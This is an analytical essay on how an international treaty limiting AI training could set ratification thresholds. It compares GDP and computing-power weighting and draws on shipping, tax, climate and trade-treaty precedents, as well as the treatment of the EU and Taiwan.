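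President Xi visited Washington later that month, and the two governments then announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had concentrated on the channel in meetings the weekend before. The channel was therefore probably the main product of the early talks. Berkowitz adds that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other.

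The two governments even use different names for their dialogue. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred term for all AI, while the Chinese State Council calls it the "AI Dialogue". The difference is harmless in a press release, but a treaty would have to settle it, because Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" only for a system capable of destroying humanity.

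Both announcements promised another exchange in or by November. Bessent said on 10 November that a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. The leaders met on 19 November, but there appears to be no public report of a separate session of the dialogue that month.

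At the meeting, the leaders did agree that a human must be involved before any major military operation is launched, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement governs how armed forces use AI, so a country could comply fully while training ever larger models. It is also an understanding between two leaders with no ratification process, so it doesn't show whether the US Senate would consent to a treaty on training.

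*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes disagreements over AI chips and export controls as still unresolved. Three days before the leaders met, the US Commerce Department had moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models. A shared limit on training would work against that aim, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the US lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

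Analysts interviewed for ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) thought substantial cooperation was unlikely soon, although modest steps might lead to more. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that the US and Chinese governments both want to avoid a catastrophe but also value AI as a means of competing with each other. AI companies face the same difficulty. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September, he warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. A treaty that took effect only after both countries had ratified it would address the worry about slowing down first, but both would still have to want the limits.

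## Who could block an AI treaty under a GDP trigger?

Suppose an AI treaty were open to every country and used the TPP's 85 percent condition, with world GDP as the base. At market exchange rates, the United States and China would each have a veto, and so would the European Union if it counted as a single party. With GDP adjusted for the cost of living, only China would have one.

### Market rates and purchasing power

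The TPP converted GDP into dollars at market exchange rates. The usual alternative is purchasing power parity (PPP), which adjusts for price differences between countries. PPPs compare the price of a basket of goods and services in each country with its price in the United States, according to *GDP per capita at purchasing-power parity by economy*, a data page from the Austrian research institute WIFO.

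The adjustment more than doubles China's GDP, which the IMF forecasts for 2026 at $21.5 trillion at market rates and $44.6 trillion at PPP. This implies that Chinese prices average about 48 percent of American ones. For India the figure is 21 percent. US GDP is $32.6 trillion on both measures, because American prices are the standard of comparison. But PPP raises the world total from $128 trillion to $224 trillion, so the US share drops from 25.5 to 14.6 percent.

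Economists disagree about whether GDP at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP) better reflects a country's power. Frankel (2026), in *Europe, the US, and China*, argues for market rates. If the United States and China competed to put a naval base on a Pacific island, they would be offering dollars and yuan at the current exchange rate. Frankel was answering Paul Krugman, who thinks PPP is the right measure for strategic comparisons. *The World in Purchasing Power Parity* (2026), a paper from the Indian prime minister's economic advisers, also argues for PPP, at least for long-term trends, because it is "unclouded by exchange rates". India's share of world GDP is almost three times as large at PPP as at market rates.

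For an AI treaty, whether to measure GDP at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity (PPP) depends on what a country is buying. Advanced chips sell at world prices, so a country's ability to import them depends on its GDP at market rates. Engineers and construction workers cost less in countries with lower prices, which PPP takes into account. Since the proposed treaties depend mainly on controlling chips, market rates seem modestly better.

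### Three vetoes or one

The table shows shares of world GDP, based on the 2026 forecasts in the October edition of the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026). Blocking the treaty takes more than 45 percent of world GDP if the threshold is 55 percent, more than 33 percent if it is 67, and more than 15 percent if it is 85. Germany has its own row and is also included in the EU total.

| | Share at market rates (percent) | Share at PPP (percent) | Veto at *q* = 55 | Veto at *q* = 67 | Veto at *q* = 85 |
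|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.5 | 14.6 | No | No | At market rates only |
| European Union | 17.8 | 13.8 | No | No | At market rates only |
| China | 16.8 | 19.9 | No | No | On both measures |
| Germany | 4.3 | 2.9 | No | No | No |
| Japan | 3.4 | 3.3 | No | No | No |
| United Kingdom | 3.3 | 2.1 | No | No | No |
| India | 3.2 | 8.6 | No | No | No |
| South Korea | 1.8 | 1.6 | No | No | No |
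| Taiwan | 0.8 | 1.1 | No | No | No |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.5 | 0.4 | No | No | No |

The United States, the EU and China would each exceed the 15 percent share needed to block the treaty if GDP were measured at market exchange rates, but only China would at purchasing power parity (PPP). American negotiators would presumably insist on market rates. China might prefer PPP, since no one else would then have a veto.

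A statistical revision could erase the US shortfall at PPP. Adding Puerto Rico, which the IMF counts separately, would lift the US share only from 14.56 to 14.63 percent. A new survey of Chinese prices could raise it more, because statisticians collect PPP prices only every few years and extrapolate in between. OECD's *The United States and China are the two largest economies* reports that a survey for 2017 put China's PPP 18 percent above the earlier estimate. Chinese prices were higher than statisticians had thought, so China's output was worth less in PPP terms. An equal revision today would cut China's 2026 GDP from $44.6 trillion to $37.8 trillion and raise the US share to 15.01 percent, just enough for a veto.

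Who holds a veto also depends on the year used to measure GDP. On the OECD's figures, the United States and China each had about 16 percent of world GDP at PPP in 2017, so either could have blocked a treaty with an 85 percent threshold. By 2025 the US share had fallen to 14.6 percent, according to the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which is too small for a veto.

An 85 percent threshold is also much harder to reach when it is measured against world GDP than when it is measured against the combined GDP of twelve signatories, as in the TPP. The parties in the table together account for only 73 percent of world GDP at market rates. To reach 85 percent, they would need at least seven more countries, for example Russia, Brazil, Canada, Mexico, Australia, Turkey and Indonesia.

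A threshold of 55 percent has the opposite problem. Countries other than the United States and China hold 57.7 percent of world GDP at market rates, so the treaty could take effect without either of them. In that case, the margin would be only 2.7 percentage points, and Germany, Japan, the United Kingdom, India and France could each block the treaty. At 67 percent, the treaty could enter into force if either the United States or China stayed out, but not if both did.

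### A base of ten signatories

The TPP counted only its signatories' GDP. A plausible group of ten signatories for an AI treaty would be the United States, China, Germany, France, the Netherlands, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates. The group includes the two leading AI powers, several other large economies and two smaller countries that help make or host chips. Taiwan is left out because its status is disputed.

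The United States has 40.7 percent of this group's GDP at market rates and 25.9 percent at PPP. China has 26.9 and 35.4 percent, and India has 5.1 and 15.2 percent. Each of the other seven has less than 7 percent on both measures. The next table shows who would have a veto and how that changes with the list of signatories.

| Signatories | Measure | Veto at *q* = 55 | Veto at *q* = 67 | Veto at *q* = 85 |
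|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ten | Market rates | None | US | US, China |
| The ten | PPP | None | China | China, US, India |
| Brazil instead of the United Arab Emirates | Market rates | None | US | US, China |
| Brazil instead of the United Arab Emirates | PPP | None | China | China, US |
| The ten without China | Market rates | US | US | US |
| The ten without China | PPP | None | US | US, India |
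| The EU instead of Germany, France and the Netherlands | Market rates | None | US | US, EU, China |
| The EU instead of Germany, France and the Netherlands | PPP | None | None | China, US, EU |

With a 67 percent threshold, the treaty could take effect without China if GDP were measured at market exchange rates, but the United States would have a veto. Measuring GDP at PPP would reverse their positions. Neither government is likely to accept a clause that could bind it while its main competitor is not bound.

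India's veto is even more fragile. India has 15.2 percent of the ten signatories' combined GDP at PPP, but if Brazil signed instead of the United Arab Emirates, the total would grow and India's share would drop to 14.7 percent, too little for a veto. Once governments know that the list of signatories affects who has a veto, they will have reason to bargain over it.

Drafters who want only the United States and China to have a veto could choose 80 percent. With the original ten countries, this works at both market rates and PPP, because every other country is more than four points short of the 20 percent needed to block the treaty. It fails if the EU joins as one party in place of the three EU members among the ten, because the EU would hold 24.6 percent at market rates and 21.5 percent at PPP.

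A minimum number of ratifications would still have some effect. At market exchange rates, the United States and China together have 67.6 percent of the ten countries' combined GDP, so they could meet a 67 percent threshold alone. To meet an 85 percent threshold, they would also need Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom, which would bring the total to 85.1 percent. A minimum of six ratifications, as in the TPP, would then require one more country, and the United Arab Emirates would count as much as India.

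### The case for GDP

GDP figures are already public, so governments would not have to disclose anything new. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook (WEO)* (2026) database comes out every April and October and goes back to 1980. It covers 197 economies, including Taiwan, which has no entry in the World Bank's or the United Nations' lists. Drafters who picked one of those lists would have to find a figure for Taiwan elsewhere or give it no weight.

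The published figures still involve judgment. *Gross domestic product, current prices*, a page from Germany's statistical office, Destatis, explains that market-rate GDP normally uses the year's official exchange rate, but a few countries get a different rate because their official one is unrealistic. Iran is an example, and the IMF changed the rate it uses for Iran from 2018 onward. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Gross domestic product based on purchasing-power-parity (PPP) share of world total* notes that the IMF is not a primary source for PPP data and produces its PPP weights solely for its own group averages, so a treaty would be using them for a purpose they were not made for.

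GDP is also hard to manipulate quickly. A government can announce a data center at short notice, but it can't expand its economy by a tenth before the next ratification deadline. Statistical revisions can be large. Nigeria raised its 2019 GDP by 40.8 percent when it updated its accounts, mostly by covering activity it had missed before. But Nigeria has about 0.3 percent of world GDP at market rates, so even a revision that large barely changes the total.

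China is a more serious test because its share is close to the 15 percent needed for a veto and it manages its currency. At market rates, China would lose its veto under a worldwide 85 percent condition if its GDP in dollars fell by about 13 percent while other countries' stayed the same. A weaker yuan could cause that fall without any change in Chinese output. Currencies do move this much, as the yen did before the TPP. China seems unlikely to manipulate the yuan to protect its veto, though, because it would have to strengthen the currency, which would make its exports more expensive.

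Currency movements can distort GDP shares even when no one intends them to. 每经网's *国际货币基金组织预测日本GDP明年或降至全球第六* (2026) ("IMF forecasts Japan's GDP may fall to sixth in the world next year") reports an IMF forecast that India and the United Kingdom will overtake Japan in 2027. Japanese media blamed slow growth and the weak yen. The drafters could reduce such effects by fixing the base year, as the TPP did, or by averaging several years. The IMF uses a three-year average of market-rate GDP when it weights countries' exchange rates and interest rates. Either method should rely on completed years, because the 2026 figures are still forecasts and assume that inflation-adjusted exchange rates stay at their August levels.

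The most important argument for using GDP is that it tracks market access, and therefore the power to punish outsiders. Frankel points out that Canada has more to lose from a break in trade with the United States than the United States does, so the larger country can use its size to coerce the smaller one. If the members of an AI treaty held 85 percent of world GDP, an outsider like Canada would find most of its export markets inside the treaty. This argument favors measuring GDP at market exchange rates rather than at purchasing power parity (PPP). India's share of world exports in 2025 was 2.5 percent, which is much closer to its 3.2 percent share of world GDP at market rates than to its 8.2 percent share at PPP.

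Russia is a harder case for the argument. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada imposed heavy sanctions. These five have 52 percent of world GDP at market rates, but that was not enough to stop the war while other big buyers stayed outside, and Russia sold more of its oil to China and India. If GDP is measured at market rates, an 85 percent condition would at least require China to join, though India could still remain outside and trade with whomever it liked.

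### The case against GDP

GDP gives a lot of weight to economies that have no developer near the frontier. None of the leading AI models comes from India, yet at PPP India would have a veto over the ten-state treaty, as the United States would. The best argument for giving India a veto is that it has many capable engineers, and a treaty that also restricted research into better algorithms would need its cooperation. But GDP doesn't measure engineering skill either, and India would have no veto at market rates even though its engineers would be just as capable.

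Above a fairly low level, GDP is a poor guide to who can train a large model. This weakens another defense of the GDP trigger, that it captures countries that could become frontier developers later. Germany could certainly pay for the $1.2 billion of chips needed to reach 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, which comes to 0.02 percent of its annual GDP. The United Arab Emirates, whose economy is about an eighth the size, would have to spend 0.2 percent. Access to chips, electricity and expertise matters more than this difference in GDP.

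Chip-producing and chip-hosting states have little weight under a GDP trigger, which is a more serious problem. The United Arab Emirates hosts large AI data centers but has a smaller share of world GDP than Argentina. If it refused to join, its absence would make little difference to whether an 85 percent condition was met, and developers from member states could have a reason to move their training there. The treaty could forbid that, but the trigger would not help bring the country in.

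Taiwan, the main maker of AI chips, has only 0.8 percent of world GDP at market rates and 1.1 percent at purchasing power parity (PPP). In *2026全球經濟體排行！台灣衝上第20名 印尼、印度成超狂黑馬* (2026) ("2026 world economy rankings: Taiwan jumps to 20th, Indonesia and India are the wild dark horses"), the Taiwanese news site 三立新聞網 welcomed Taiwan's place among the twenty largest economies by PPP. Taiwan's leverage comes from supplying something that others can't easily replace, which GDP doesn't measure. China has the same kind of leverage with its rare earth minerals, which Frankel gives as an example of economic coercion.

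Raising the threshold wouldn't solve this. At market exchange rates, Taiwan would have a veto only if the threshold were above 99.2 percent of world GDP. All 21 countries with larger economies would then have a veto too, including Switzerland and Poland.

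## Which state, if any, should be credited with computing power?

Weighting by GDP gives Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates almost no say over a treaty that would depend on both. Weighting by computing power might fix this, but drafters would first have to decide which state to credit with that power. National statisticians faced the same problem with output and now publish two measures. GDP counts a factory's production in the country where the factory stands, whoever owns it, while gross national income counts the earnings in the country where the owners live. The two figures are far apart for Ireland, where many American companies book profits. Governments have not agreed on either rule for AI chips.

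### One cluster and four governments

Suppose a data center in Abu Dhabi holds chips equal to 100,000 H100s, about half a percent of the world's total at the end of 2025. Factories in Taiwan made the chips, an American cloud company owns them, and a developer in France rents them to train a model.

| Credit goes to the state that | State | What its government could do about a forbidden training run |
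|---|---|---|
| Made the chips | Taiwan | Refuse to sell more chips |
| Hosts them | United Arab Emirates | Send in inspectors, cut the power, seize the hardware |
| Is home to their owner | United States | Order the company to end the lease, and fine it at home |
| Is home to their user | France | Forbid the run and prosecute the developer |

Crediting the state where the chips were made can be ruled out. Taiwan's government has little control over chips that left the island years ago, and the rule would credit almost all of the world's computing power to one place. The other three options are serious candidates, because each of those governments could stop the training run.

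Real projects are at least as complicated. Epoch AI's list of large computing clusters includes Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI as its user. The site is part of a larger campus that the Emirati company G42 would build and then operate with several American companies. The list also includes a cluster in Abilene, Texas, that Oracle was expected to lease and pass on to Microsoft, which would rent it to OpenAI. All three companies are American, so the arrangement doesn't affect which state gets the credit, but a similar one in the Gulf could involve three countries.

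*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) maps the positions that countries hold in the AI supply chain and shows how much hosting and ownership can differ. Swiss companies are linked to nine positions, while activity on Swiss soil accounts for one. Vietnam has the opposite pattern, with one position held by its companies and four on its territory. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link is enough by itself to establish government control.

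Whichever government gets the credit, the treaty could still require France to police its developers, the United States its cloud companies and the Emirates its data centers. The crediting rule only decides whose ratification adds the computing power to the total. But the rule should not be arbitrary, because the treaty would enter into force too early if it reached the threshold by counting computing power its members can't control.

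### Where the chips are

Since 2022, 72 percent of AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The Chinese figure includes chips made in China. Epoch AI calculated these shares from customs records and data on domestic production. This works because companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of the supply crosses a border there and leaves a record, according to *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The United States holds over 70 percent of global AI computing power, widening its lead over China"), a 2026 article on the Taiwanese site Yam News. The article also reports that the American share rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026.

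According to that article, China has about 18 percent of the total number of chips, nearly twice its share of computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. A treaty that counted chips would therefore credit China with a much larger share than one that counted H100-equivalents.

The 72 percent figure describes where chips went over about four years, but a treaty would more likely need the stock in working order on a given day. Customs records also show only that a shipment crossed a border, so a server later moved to another country can remain credited to the wrong one. The importing and exporting countries' records don't always match, either. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Drafters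 would therefore get different answers depending on which country's records they used.

An older Epoch AI measure, which added up individual clusters, estimated that as of May 2025 about three-quarters of the world's cluster performance was in the United States and 15 percent was in China. China's share may have fallen since then, but the two methods are too different to show by how much. Under an 85 percent condition, China would be right at the threshold for a veto by the older figure and well below it by the newer one.

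### Who owns them

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone owned around 25 percent, or about 5 million H100-equivalents. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

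Epoch AI gets these figures by dividing each chip designer's sales among the buyers. Nvidia has said that roughly half of its data center revenue comes from its largest four or five customers, and outside analysts have estimated how much of that comes from Microsoft, Meta and others. Epoch AI credits Google's and Amazon's own chips to those companies and all of Huawei's to China. It identifies China's legal Nvidia purchases largely from sales of models like the H20, which Nvidia designed to stay within American export controls. The work is careful, but it relies on earnings calls and analysts' reports, so a government that disliked its share would have many grounds to dispute it.

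The dataset also has no national totals. China's 5 percent and the five companies' 71 percent leave about 24 percent, which includes SpaceX, smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave and Nebius, research laboratories, and businesses that buy their own chips. It also includes "sovereign AI" projects, which governments outside the United States support to further their national interests. These projects made up around 15 percent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, but companies seem to own most of them. CoreWeave and SpaceX are American too, so the American share must be above 71 percent, but the published figures don't show by how much.

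Epoch AI assigns chips to owners without strict legal criteria, and notes that outside investors or a data center's builder may own part of what it credits to a technology company. Lenders may hold some of the rest as collateral. When a developer rents chips, Epoch credits them to the cloud company. A treaty would need firmer definitions. If an Emirati fund and an American cloud company set up a joint venture, the drafters would have to specify in the annex whether its chips are Emirati, American or half of each. Epoch also counts chips on delivery, sometimes when they have reached only the firm that assembles the servers, which can be months before anyone switches them on.

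### Who uses them

Crediting computing power to the user's home state fits a treaty on training most closely, because the developer using the chips chooses what to train. However, this option also has the least data. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five developers in December 2025. The table also shows where each developer got its chips.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range | Main source of chips |
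|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its parent company |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented, mostly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Its parent company |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Its own |

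The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, roughly 30 percent of the world total of about 20 million. The rest runs advertising systems, serves ordinary cloud customers or belongs to developers that Epoch AI hasn't covered. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that the first release covered only US developers because its researchers know that industry best. The figures omit DeepSeek and the other Chinese laboratories, so they can't be used to calculate national shares.

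Even the five covered developers rarely publish how much computing power they have. Only OpenAI has disclosed its capacity over several years, and it reported electrical power, from which Epoch AI infers the chips. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI also has to guess how the parent company divides its chips between the laboratory and everything else. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a rule based on the developer's home could credit its 1.6 million H100-equivalents to the United Kingdom.

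A share based on who uses the computing power might be out of date before the depositary had finished circulating it, because rental contracts can change faster than any treaty annex can be amended. SpaceX built its data centers for its own models and now rents some of the capacity to Anthropic and Google. In 2025 OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training and half to answer users' requests, and it could have changed that split at will.

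### Chips off the books

The ownership figures above exclude chips smuggled into China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had arrived this way by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of all the computing power in China.

The analysts estimated the same quantity in two ways. On the supply side, they added up the chips reported missing or diverted in indictments and press investigations, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They then adjusted for allegations that may be false, chips that may never have reached China, and smuggling that no one has detected. The last adjustment matters most. Their central guess is that a quarter of diverted computing power is detected, but they allow for anything from 10 to 80 percent. After all three adjustments, their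 central estimate was about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

On the demand side, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, and allowed for buyers who bypass dealers. The result was about 700,000. The two results overlap considerably, which is somewhat reassuring, although both use a few of the same press reports. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, well inside Epoch AI's range.

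Chinese companies also rent computing power in other countries, which is separate from smuggling. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts this remote access along with domestic, legally imported and smuggled chips, and estimates a total of about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It calls this an eighth of the world's total, but 2.8 million is 14 percent of the 20 million it cites.

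China's share therefore depends heavily on the rule. The second row below adds the smuggling estimates to Chinese companies' legal holdings of a little over 1 million.

| What counts as China's | Share of the world total (percent) |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own legally, end of 2025 | Just over 5 |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | About 9 (range 7 to 14) |
| Computing power that has ended up in China since 2022 | About 10 |
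| Everything Chinese users can reach, including rented chips abroad | 12.5 to 14 |
| Performance of clusters in China, May 2025 | 15 |
| Number of AI chips, ignoring their speed | About 18 |

Smuggled chips would be hard to handle under any rule for crediting computing power. If the treaty credited them to China, illegal imports would increase China's influence over when the treaty takes effect. If it ignored them, the threshold calculation would overstate the other parties' share of the world's computing power. Counting them would also require China to declare how many there were, and it might accept a smaller share to avoid a detailed declaration. Default estimates like those in the ozone treaty, which stood unless a government objected, would at least put the burden of producing better evidence on the government most likely to have it.

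### Ships and their flags

Shipping has faced this problem for longer. A Greek company may order a ship from a South Korean yard, register it in Liberia and charter it to a Swiss trader. Under the law of the sea, the ship has the nationality of the state whose flag it flies, and that state must inspect and regulate it. Treaties made at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations shipping agency, therefore credit tonnage to the flag state, regardless of the owner's nationality.

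The Hong Kong Convention, which governments adopted at the IMO in 2009, is a recent case. It covers the scrapping of old ships, much of which takes place on beaches in South Asia, where workers cut up hulls containing asbestos and oil. Under Article 17, the convention would take effect 24 months after states had met three conditions. At least fifteen had to join. Their fleets had to make up at least 40 percent of the gross tonnage of the world's merchant shipping. And their recycling yards had to be big enough for those fleets. If *R* is the sum of the most that each state's yards had recycled in any one of the previous ten years, and *F* is the tonnage flying the joining states' flags, the third condition was

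*R* ≥ 0.03 × *F*

The recycling capacity required grows with the combined fleet of the states that have joined. A flag state with a large fleet and no recycling yards therefore helps meet the 40 percent condition but makes the recycling condition harder to meet. Liberia's fleet of roughly 240 million gross tons added about 7 million tons a year to the capacity the group needed. Bangladesh, one of the biggest shipbreaking countries, joined on the same day in June 2023 and supplied that capacity. The 22 states then had about 46 percent of world tonnage, and the convention entered into force on 26 June 2025, sixteen years after its adoption.

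If the negotiators had credited ships to their owners' home states, the convention would probably still not be in force. Greek and Chinese owners control about 30 percent of the world's tonnage, and neither Greece nor China was among the 22. Liberia was decisive because foreign shipowners find its registry convenient, and an American company in Virginia runs that registry for Liberia.

The flag rule has a sound basis. The convention works through certificates that a ship needs in order to trade, and a flag state such as Liberia can withhold them. The owner's government often has no comparable power over a ship under a foreign flag. The rule's weakness is that flags are easy to change. Owners have long moved ships to an obscure registry just before the last voyage, so tonnage that counted when the state ratified may be gone when the convention's main duty applies.

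Unlike a ship, a data center has no flag state. The nearest equivalent would be a register of large clusters that lists one responsible state for each. Without a rule tying the choice of state to something physical, cloud companies could choose a lenient one, as shipowners do.

### Companies and their parents

The OECD took the opposite approach in a tax treaty. *The Multilateral Convention to Implement Amount A of Pillar One* (2023) would let countries tax part of the profits of very large multinationals that sell to their residents, even where the companies have no office. It applies to groups with more than €20 billion in revenue and profits above 10 percent of revenue. A quarter of the profit above that 10 percent would go to the countries where the customers are.

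For the convention to enter into force, at least 30 states must ratify it, and together they must be home to the parent companies of at least 60 percent of the groups expected to be covered. An annex converts the second condition into points. The ratifying states need 600 of the 1,000 points, and the United States has 486. All other states together have 514, so the convention can't enter into force without the United States. Once both conditions are met, the ratifying states would still have to decide on a starting date.

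The points count companies regardless of size, so a group that barely qualifies adds as much as one with ten times the profit. An AI treaty on the same pattern would treat Google, which has a quarter of the world's AI computing power, like any other qualifying owner.

A practical reason to credit the parent's home state is that the system needs that state's cooperation. Each group would file a single return, normally with the home state's tax authority, which would pass it on to the others. But the rule also gives the greatest weight to the government with the strongest reasons to refuse, since the companies lobby there and it may have the most revenue to lose.

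The convention is not in force. Governments still disagreed about parts of the text when the OECD published it in October 2023, and they missed their end-of-June 2024 target for signing it. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the wider OECD tax deal had no force in the United States unless Congress adopted it. No government appears to have signed the convention since. The 600-point condition has never had a real test because governments have not finished negotiating the convention. Still, they had little reason to hurry over a text that the United States could block with its 486 points.

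### A rule for AI chips

Both precedents credit the state whose officials would run the system, whether by certifying ships or by collecting tax returns. For the draft treaties on AI training, which depend on inspectors finding and watching chips, this principle points to the host state. Inspectors need its permission to enter, and it can cut off the electricity regardless of the lease terms. Location is also the easiest fact to check, because a chip is in one place at a time but can have several part-owners and hundreds of renters.

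The main objection to a location rule is that host states may be weaker than the companies they host. An American cloud company can run its servers in Abu Dhabi from Seattle, and US export controls can still apply to a chip after it leaves the country. If Washington and Abu Dhabi disagreed about a cluster, it isn't obvious that Abu Dhabi would win. The rule would also give the UAE weight for chips it could not easily replace if its American suppliers pulled out.

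Drafters could deal with this by counting a cluster only when both its host and its owner's home state have ratified. Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power. The United States hosts 70, all American-owned, and American companies own another 10 in the Gulf.

| Who has ratified | Units counted by location | Units counted by owner | Units counted if both must ratify |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States only | 70 | 80 | 70 |
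| The Gulf host only | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The double test counts a cluster only when the treaty binds both governments. But it also means that a state's share isn't fixed. The Gulf host brings 10 units if the United States has joined and none if it hasn't, so an annex couldn't list one number for each country, as GATT and the bribery convention did. Because so much American-owned capacity is in the United States, the simpler location rule may be good enough for now. The case for the double test will get stronger if the large campuses planned for the Gulf go ahead.

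Another advantage of location over ownership is that it is harder to change. A company can transfer ownership of its chips to a foreign subsidiary by contract, but moving 100,000 chips abroad requires a site with enough power and cooling. New chips can be installed anywhere, though, so a fixed reference date would matter as much here as it did for Japan's GDP.

### Counting the European Union once

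Under any crediting rule, a body's weight counts toward the threshold only if that body can become a party to the treaty. Such bodies are usually states. The main exception is the European Union, whose members have given it the power to make treaties on some subjects. If the EU and its members both join, German chips could be counted twice, once for Germany and once for the EU.

The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement have nearly the same rule for counting the EU's ratification. Under Article 21 of the Paris Agreement, it "shall not be counted as additional to those deposited by its member States". On 5 October 2016, the EU ratified the agreement along with seven of its then 28 members. Those seven counted toward the number of parties and the share of emissions needed for entry into force, but the EU's own ratification counted toward neither. The emissions of the 21 members that had not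 yet ratified did not count, although the EU as a whole was now bound.

This works when the EU's members ratify too, but on some subjects they don't, because EU law reserves the treaty to the Union. The EU signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in its own name in 2024, and its AI Act already regulates large models, so it could argue that a limit on training was a matter for the EU alone. Members could reply that national security remains their responsibility under the EU's founding treaty, and that inspecting data centers that serve armies and intelligence agencies would surely affect it. The likely result is a mixed agreement, which the EU and its members would each have to ratify for the parts within their powers.

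Under the Paris wording, the EU's ratification isn't counted in addition to its members' ratifications, but the wording doesn't specify how much weight it carries if no member ratifies. For AI, the drafters could list the computing power of each of the 27 members separately and count it once, as soon as either that member or the EU acting for it accepted the limits on training. If the EU had the authority to accept for all its members, it could add all 27 shares at once. Otherwise, the shares would be added as each member accepted.

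### Taiwan

Taiwan has its own government, army and export controls, but most states don't recognize it as a state. In 1971 the UN General Assembly gave China's seat to the government in Beijing. The Secretary-General follows the Assembly on such matters, so Taiwan could not join a treaty deposited with the United Nations and open to "all States".

Trade agreements have a way around this problem. The agreement that set up the World Trade Organization is open to any state or "separate customs territory" that fully controls its own external trade. Taiwan joined on 1 January 2002 as the Separate Customs Territory of Taiwan, Penghu, Kinmen and Matsu, three weeks after China. It has the ordinary rights and duties of a member, and no other member had to recognize it as a state. The TPP used similar language for later applicants, and Taiwan applied to its successor, the CPTPP, in 2021.

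The convention on tuna and similar fish in the western and central Pacific offers another model. It lets a "fishing entity" agree to be bound by delivering a written document to the depositary, which is New Zealand, as it was for the TPP. Taiwan takes part in the convention's commission under the name Chinese Taipei. A treaty on AI could similarly define a "chip-producing entity" or a separate customs territory. The customs label would suit rules on chip exports well. It would fit a ban on training poorly, because training is a matter of domestic law, although only Taiwan's authorities could enforce such a ban on the island.

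The main difficulty is getting Beijing's consent. It tolerated the arrangement at the WTO when it was seeking membership for itself, and it could ask for something in return for tolerating another one. It might also propose that Taiwan's computing power be credited to China. That would violate the principle that weight should follow the power to enforce, because Chinese inspectors can't enter a data center in Taiwan.

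If the negotiators can't agree on a status for Taiwan, they should at least exclude its computing power from the total used to calculate the 85 percent. Including it raises the threshold for everyone else. If Taiwan hosted 2 percent of the total and had no way to ratify, the treaty would need ratification by states with 86.7 percent of the computing power that could join (85 of the remaining 98 percentage points). Excluding Taiwan would fix this, but its chip factories would still be outside the treaty and would need a separate agreement.

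### Why companies cannot ratify

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that companies own most of the world's AI supercomputers. However, the Vienna Convention covers only treaties between states, and its companion convention adds only those involving international organizations, so neither provides for companies to join a treaty directly. After Iran nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, Britain argued before the International Court of Justice that the company's 1933 concession was also a treaty between Britain and Iran. The court held in 1952 that it was only a contract between a government and a foreign company.

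Companies can still have a formal role. At the International Labour Organization, each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and all four vote on the text of new labor treaties. Only governments can then ratify the treaties.

Governments founded Inmarsat in the 1970s as a satellite organization for ships at sea. Each member government signed a convention and either signed a separate operating agreement itself or named a public or private body to sign it. The United States named Comsat, a private company. The signatories of the operating agreement paid for the satellites and held investment shares. The convention could enter into force only when states representing 95 percent of the initial shares had joined, and Comsat's share was credited to the United States.

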